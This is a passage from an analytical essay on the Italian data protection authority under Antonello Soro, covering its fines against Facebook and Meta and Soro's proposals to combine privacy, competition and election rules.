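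The Garante fined Facebook for giving data to the app without informing people or asking for their consent. This was a breach whether or not Cambridge Analytica ever received the data. But what happened to the data afterwards matters for assessing the alarm Soro raised in March 2018. The Garante found no evidence that Cambridge Analytica had used the data on Italian voters, and the election features it objected to were Facebook's own.

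### Was the fine too small?

Facebook responded to the June fine by saying it was "strongly committed to protecting privacy" and had hired more than 20,000 people to work on security in the past year. The news agency AFP reported in *Italy fines Facebook over Cambridge Analytica case* (2019) that critics thought the fine too low for such a large company, while analysts pointed out that the offence predated the new European law. Facebook's revenue in 2018 averaged about €1 million every eleven minutes.

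The Italian website LabParlamento dismissed the earlier €52,000 as "peanuts" and contrasted the €1 million with the US Federal Trade Commission's $5 billion penalty of July 2019. The American penalty is not a very fair comparison, because it punished Facebook for breaking a 2012 privacy settlement and covered much more than Cambridge Analytica. The British regulator's £500,000 fine, the most the old UK law allowed, is a closer comparison. Facebook appealed but later agreed to pay without admitting liability. IAPP noted that the Italian fine was the largest Facebook had yet faced over the affair. The critics had a good case against the old Italian law, but the Garante had used most of the power it had.

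Any appeal in Italy evidently did not overturn the decisions, because the Garante was still citing both as precedents at the end of 2022.

### Facebook tries again in 2022

Facebook continued to build election features despite the Garante's objections. For the European elections of May 2019, it showed Italians a new message, "It's time to vote!", and invited them to share that they had voted. The Garante took its doubts to the Irish authority. Facebook could not resolve all the questions the authority raised, and it did not run the feature for Ireland's general election.

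A redesigned version, "Election Day Information", appeared before Italy's general election of 25 September 2022 and sent people to the interior ministry's website. This time the GDPR applied, and the Garante had to work with the Irish authority. On 21 September the Garante asked Meta what data the feature collected and on what legal basis. Meta's reply the next day left out most of what the Garante wanted. On 23 September the Garante asked Meta to suspend the feature, and Meta refused late that evening. Meta said it would aggregate the data within 90 days and might share them with researchers, government partners or election bodies. The Garante had also asked the Irish authority to consider urgent measures before the vote, but the Irish authority took none.

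Meta said it had already consulted the Irish authority about the feature. The Garante replied that this review had covered only how clearly Meta explained the feature to users, not whether it had a legal basis for using their data. The Garante set out these objections in a formal decision in December, nearly three months after the election. Soro had already left office, but the delay supports his complaint that European procedures were too slow.

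### The €805 million sanction of November 2026

On 14 November 2026 the Garante announced a fine of €805 million against Meta Platforms Ireland, formerly Facebook Ireland. The case concerned the Facebook app for Android, which since 2023 had offered to look through users' photo galleries and suggest pictures and videos to post. A consumer group in Bolzano complained, and the Garante opened an investigation in July 2025.

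imgpress' *Facebook* (2026) carried the Garante's account of what it found. The app asked for access to the gallery once, for several functions together, and told users only that this would "enable other functions". The suggestions were on by default. A user who gave full permission let the app read every photo and video on the phone, usually for good, and neither the user nor the Garante could check which of them it actually used. Meta denied using the pictures to train artificial intelligence, and the Garante did not investigate that question. It plans to look separately at a function from 2026 that processes gallery content in the cloud.

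Meta argued that the case belonged to the Irish authority. The Garante rejected this because it had based the case on the Italian version of the ePrivacy directive, not on the GDPR. The directive, an older EU law best known for cookie banners, protects the device itself. A company needs consent before it reads information on someone's phone, whether or not it sends the information anywhere or causes any harm. The directive has no one-stop shop, so each national authority can act on its own. France's regulator had already used this route to fine Google and Facebook over cookies, and the country's highest administrative court had upheld it in Google's case.

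Under the Italian Code, breaches of this rule nevertheless carry the GDPR's higher range of fines. The Garante could therefore act alone, as it had in 2019, but without the old limit on the amount. It set the fine at about 0.47% of the group's turnover, roughly an eighth of the 4% maximum.

The fine was 805 times larger than the one in 2019, but it also covered far more people, about 20 million Android users in Italy. It came to around €40 per person, compared with less than €5 in 2019. Sky TG24's *Garante privacy* (2026) reported that the Garante gave Meta 60 days to ask for consent to this function separately and to turn it off by default, including for people who had already granted access.

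When setting the fine, the Garante counted Meta's poor cooperation during the inquiry against the company, a criticism it had also made in 2019 and 2022. It gave Meta some credit for changes made after the complaint, but said they came late and reached only people who updated the app. It also counted "a previous decision of 2019" against Meta, without saying which one.

The 2022 election decision refers to two decisions from 2019, the January ban and the June fine. Both came out of the Cambridge Analytica inquiry, but the June order is more likely to be the one the Garante meant, because it imposed a fine and named Facebook Ireland directly. In June 2019 the Garante mentioned only the app when describing that fine, but a statement by Garante Privacy (2022) linked it to "Candidati" as well. If the Garante meant the June order, that fine, which critics had called trivial, helped to increase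 a much larger one seven years later.

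## How did he want privacy, competition and election rules to work together?

Soro's proposals share the idea that if power over markets and voters comes from personal data, data protection law can limit that power before other authorities have to step in. He never set the proposals out in one document. Most of them take up a few paragraphs in his speeches to parliament of July 2018 and May 2019, and he left the details to others.

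### Leaving without losing everything

The GDPR gives people a right to data portability. They can ask a company for a machine-readable copy of the data they have given it, or have the company send the data to another service where this is technically feasible. In July 2018 Soro told parliament that wide use of this right could weaken the oligopolies by reducing lock-in, which occurs when users stay with a service because it is too hard to leave. But he thought it also required interoperability, meaning that competing services can work with one another.

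Portability lets someone who leaves a messaging app take her photos and contacts with her, but her friends are still on the old app. If the new app cannot exchange messages with the old one, she will probably go back.

The GDPR right to data portability is also slow, because a company normally has a month to respond. In 2022 the AGCM, Italy's competition authority, opened a case against Google after the Italian firm Hoda complained that Google was obstructing portability. Hoda's app, Weople, acted for users in collecting their data from other companies. The AGCM closed the case in 2023 when Google promised to make direct transfers to other services easier. The case is close to what Soro had in mind, because a competition authority helped to enforce a privacy right.

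The EU's Digital Markets Act has gone further. Since March 2024 it has required "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that the European Commission designates, to offer free, continuous and real-time data portability. It also obliges Meta to open WhatsApp to competing messaging services that request it. In November 2025 Meta began letting European users exchange messages with people on two small apps, BirdyChat and Haiket.

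Signal, a better-known competitor, had declined to connect because it feared that doing so would weaken privacy. Soro's proposal raises the same problem. Kogan's personality test obtained data about its users' friends because Facebook had opened its system to outside developers, so interoperability needs strict limits on what data the other service receives.

### "Antitrust by design" and the WhatsApp case

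In May 2019 Soro described data protection as "antitrust by design". The phrase adapts "privacy by design", the principle that companies should build safeguards into a product from the start. Competition authorities usually act after a company has abused its position, and they often begin with prices, so they have little to measure when a service is free. Data protection law governs the data that such a service takes from its users, and it can stop a company from combining data before the combination makes it more powerful.

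Soro's example was Facebook and WhatsApp. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it could not reliably match the two services' accounts automatically. In August 2016 WhatsApp changed its terms so that it could share users' phone numbers and other data with Facebook. The Commission left the purchase in place but fined Facebook €110 million in May 2017 for giving misleading information, because Facebook staff had known in 2014 that matching was possible. That month the AGCM fined WhatsApp €3 million for making users believe they had to accept the sharing to keep using the app, although existing users could refuse.

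Soro thought other authorities could also act on a privacy breach in a case like this. The AGCM could treat an evasive privacy notice as an unfair commercial practice, and a competition authority could treat a dominant company's unlawful pooling of data, including data from third parties, as an abuse of dominance. Ideally neither would be necessary, because Facebook would have had to keep WhatsApp's data separate until users freely agreed to let it combine them.

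Soro referred to "the decision" on Facebook and WhatsApp without saying who made it. His description of the abuse best fits an order that Germany's competition authority had issued in February 2019. The order prohibited Facebook from combining its users' data with data from WhatsApp, Instagram and outside websites unless the users voluntarily consented.

However, the phrase "antitrust by design" overstates what data protection can do. The GDPR restricts how a company gathers and uses data, but it does not limit how large the company can become. If hundreds of millions of people validly consent, the company can lawfully hold a stock of data that no competitor can match.

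### Are personal data a price?

In February 2019 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, proposed paying internet users a "data dividend", a share of the wealth that technology companies make from their data. Soro accepted that the proposal aimed to correct an unequal relationship, but objected that it still treated personal data as something to sell. He feared the growth of a digital underclass, a "Fifth Estate" of people willing to give up their freedom along with their data in return for services that only seemed free.

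Some of those people might reply that they already give their data away and would rather be paid. Soro's better argument is that a small payment matters most to people who have little, so they would be the most likely to accept it, and privacy could become something that only the better-off can afford to keep.

In August 2019 Soro's authority, the Garante, asked the European Data Protection Board for its view on Weople, an app that promised users a share of the money it made from their data. Weople used the right to data portability, which Soro had praised, for the kind of trade in personal data that he distrusted. Saija, in *Piattaforme e trattamento dei dati personali*, describes a November 2024 decision on a platform with this kind of business model. The Garante held that the platform needed its customers' consent and warned that payment could make that consent less free, especially for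 vulnerable people.

The AGCM's position looks harder to reconcile with Soro's. In late 2018 the AGCM fined Facebook €10 million, partly for telling new users that the service was free without making clear that it used their data commercially. Facebook replied that consumer law did not apply, because personal data are protected by a fundamental right and cannot be a price. This principle was very like Soro's, but Facebook was using it against one of the regulators he wanted to involve. The courts cut the fine to €5 million but rejected Facebook's argument, and the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, confirmed the result in March 2021.

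Soro had allowed for this outcome by describing data as both an economic resource and the object of a fundamental right. On that view, a regulator can recognise that companies profit from data, and punish them for hiding that fact, without approving the sale of data. An EU directive on digital content, adopted two weeks after his 2019 speech, takes much the same approach. It gives consumers contractual rights when they supply data instead of money, while its preamble states that personal data are not a commodity.

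His proposal on evasive notices has since become ordinary practice. In May 2024 the AGCM penalised Meta for not promptly telling people signing up to Instagram that it used their data commercially. Saija also cites a January 2025 judgment in which the Council of State required platforms to explain profiling so that users can understand it immediately, without following further links, because most users do not spend long on preliminary information.

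### What the three authorities recommended

On 30 May 2017 the Garante, the AGCM and the communications authority, AGCOM, opened a joint inquiry into big data. They issued recommendations in July 2019 and published the full findings on 10 February 2020. Similar studies abroad had involved only competition authorities, and MediaLaws called this the first joint effort by all three kinds of regulator.

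The authorities concluded that control of data can give a company market power even when its service is free. They therefore thought competition policy should consider quality, innovation and fairness as well as price. They also recommended open standards to make data portability easier, stronger merger control, higher fines under consumer law and permanent coordination among themselves. The Garante's influence is clearest in a warning that companies may still be able to identify people from supposedly anonymous data.

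Parliament and the government later acted on some of this. A 2022 law allowed the AGCM to examine certain mergers below the usual size thresholds, and a 2023 decree doubled the maximum fine for unfair commercial practices to €10 million. Coordination between the authorities went less well. Each had written its own chapter of the report, and the AGCM and the Garante signed a cooperation agreement only in July 2025. Crespi (2026) explains in *Dall'ibridazione regolatoria alla leale collaborazione* that they agreed to pass on evidence of breaches in each other's field and to set up a joint technical group. Saija still wants a permanent forum for all the digital regulators. Crespi notes that Germany, France, Ireland and the Netherlands already have one.

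### How the courts made cooperation compulsory

Facebook challenged the German order of 2019, and the dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice. In *Meta Platforms* (case C-252/21), decided on 4 July 2023, the court ruled that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR if it needs that finding to establish an abuse of dominance. Soro had proposed linking privacy and competition law in this way. The court also held that a company's dominance is relevant to whether its users have freely consented.

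The court set conditions to prevent competition authorities from developing their own version of privacy law. A competition authority must check whether a data protection authority or the court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it cannot depart from that ruling on the privacy question, though it can draw its own conclusions under competition law. If not, it must consult the data protection authority. It can continue alone if that authority has no objection or does not reply within a reasonable time.

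Italy's courts extended this duty to consumer protection in a case about Telepass, a company best known for its motorway toll devices, which offered car insurance quotes through its app. In 2021 the AGCM fined Telepass and its insurance broker €2 million, partly because insurers passed customers' data back to Telepass for commercial use, and customers could discover this only from the privacy notice. The Council of State annulled the fine in January 2024 because the AGCM had asked AGCOM and the insurance regulator for their opinions, but not the Garante.

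The AGCM appealed to the Corte di Cassazione, and the Garante opposed the appeal. The AGCM argued that the consumer code required it to consult only sector regulators, such as those for energy or insurance, and that the Council of State had invented a rule that only parliament could make. In *Cass. civ., Sez. Unite, Ord., n. 21030* (2026), filed on 21 June, the court rejected the appeal and ordered the AGCM to pay the Garante's legal costs. Formally, the court could decide only whether the Council of State had exceeded its powers, not whether it had interpreted the law correctly. But it strongly supported the Council's interpretation, deriving the duty to consult from the EU treaty principle of sincere cooperation.

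Sarzana (2026), in *Sezioni Unite della Cassazione*, says the ruling will affect every AGCM investigation of an unfair practice that involves personal data. Cappai (2025) had already asked whether a "cooperative" form of legality was emerging, a term he admitted was close to provocative because the idea came from judges. The AGCM's complaint deserves some sympathy, since a lower court had found the Telepass conduct proven and the fine was overturned because one public body had not asked another for its opinion. Requiring public bodies to consult each other makes decisions more consistent, but it also gives companies another ground for appeal.

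### Keeping data apart by law

The Digital Markets Act made the German approach a general rule. Gatekeepers need a user's consent to combine personal data from their main platform services with data from their other services, and they must offer users who refuse a less personalised but equivalent service. The Commission can enforce this rule without proving an abuse of dominance, so it is the closest thing in current law to "antitrust by design".

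Meta responded to the tighter rules by asking Facebook and Instagram users to choose between paying a subscription and accepting personalised advertising. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million because users who refused personalised advertising had no free equivalent that used less of their data. After further talks, Meta agreed to give European users a free option with adverts that are less personalised from January 2026.

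The Commission had consulted the Irish data protection authority, as *Meta Platforms* required. But Crespi points out that the Irish authority had not yet made its own final decision on the same business model when the Commission imposed the fine. She suspects its advice was incomplete because it was waiting for an opinion from the European Data Protection Board. In October 2025 the Commission and the Board published joint draft guidelines on applying the two laws together. These should help more than case-by-case consultation, since companies will know in advance what both regulators expect.

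### Did the GDPR help the largest companies?

Soro assumed that stricter privacy rules would weaken the dominant companies. The evidence from the GDPR's first years mostly suggests the opposite. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the outside firms that websites use for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these firms and tended to drop the smaller ones. Concentration in this market therefore rose by 17%, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook.

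Small developers suffered too. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen and colleagues estimated that the regulation caused about a third of the apps on Google's store to disappear and halved the number of new ones. Some of the lost apps may have had little value, but the fall in new ones makes it less likely that newcomers will challenge the big platforms.

The objection has two good replies. First, the overall rise in concentration that Johnson and colleagues measured had faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted among advertising firms, the group regulators watched most closely. Second, uneven enforcement may explain part of the large platforms' advantage. Geradin, Karanikioti and Katsifis argue in *GDPR Myopia* (2021) that these platforms could cite privacy when refusing to share data with competitors, while still moving data freely among their own services.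 The rule on combining data addresses this problem. The studies are therefore strong evidence against relying on the GDPR alone, but weaker evidence against Soro's proposal to use it together with competition law.

A recent Italian case supports using privacy and competition rules together. Apple requires other companies' apps to ask permission before tracking users, through a prompt Apple designed. Developers then had to ask again to satisfy privacy law. In December 2025 the AGCM fined Apple more than €98 million, finding that it had abused its dominance by imposing a burden out of proportion to the privacy benefit. The AGCM worked with the Garante on the investigation, which made it harder for Apple to present the dispute as one between competition and privacy.

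### The rules for elections

Soro had fewer proposals for elections. He feared that techniques from commercial profiling were undermining fair competition between parties. In May 2019 he welcomed a recent EU rule that he said punished the unlawful use of personal data to influence election results.

The rule, adopted that March, does connect the two fields. If a national data protection authority finds a breach, the EU body that supervises European political parties asks a committee of independent experts whether a party used the breach to try to influence a European Parliament election. A party that did so can lose 5% of its annual budget. But the rule is much narrower than Soro made it sound. It covers only European parties and their foundations. Most European parties, such as the European People's Party, are federations of national parties. The rule does not apply to the national parties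 themselves, which run most of the campaigning, or to Facebook.

Later laws applied to the platforms themselves. The Digital Services Act prohibits them from using sensitive data, including political opinions, to target adverts. Since 10 October 2025 a separate regulation has required political adverts to state who paid for them and whether they were targeted. Political advertisers can now use personal data to target people online only if those people provided the data themselves and explicitly consented to its use for political advertising.

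Google and Meta both stopped selling political adverts in the EU rather than comply. This ended paid political microtargeting on their platforms more completely than Soro could have expected, but it also removed a cheap way for lesser-known candidates to reach voters. In *Political Advertising Online and Offline* (2021), Fowler and colleagues found that a much wider range of American candidates advertised on Facebook than on television. The loss may not change many votes. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (2025), Allcott and colleagues hid political adverts from some users for six weeks and found almost no effect on those users' knowledge, opinions or turnout. Politicians can still post for free, so the platforms' ranking software now has more influence over which politicians people see.

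### The Rousseau case

The Garante's most direct intervention in Italian party politics concerned the security of Rousseau, the platform Five Star members used to choose candidates and vote on policy. Soro reported in 2018, without naming the platform, that after the 2017 data breach the Garante had told the operators to improve security and to make votes anonymous once polling had closed.

The Garante returned to the case in April 2019 and found that several administrators with extensive access shared login details. Anyone using those logins could have viewed or altered votes, and investigators might not have been able to tell who had done it. The €50,000 fine therefore protected the integrity of the voting as well as members' privacy, although the case involved no election law.

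Luigi Di Maio, Five Star's leader and Italy's deputy prime minister, also objected to Soro's past in the Democratic Party. It was fair to worry about giving a former party politician authority over how other parties handle their members' votes, but the objection did not answer the findings about shared logins. When Soro finished his speech to parliament a month later, the audience applauded for a long time. Blitz Quotidiano's *Antonello Soro, l'elogio del Garante nell'era della "algocrazia"* suggested the applause was perhaps partly a response to Di Maio. The board's term was about to end, and Five Star, as the largest party in parliament, would have a major say in choosing the next board.
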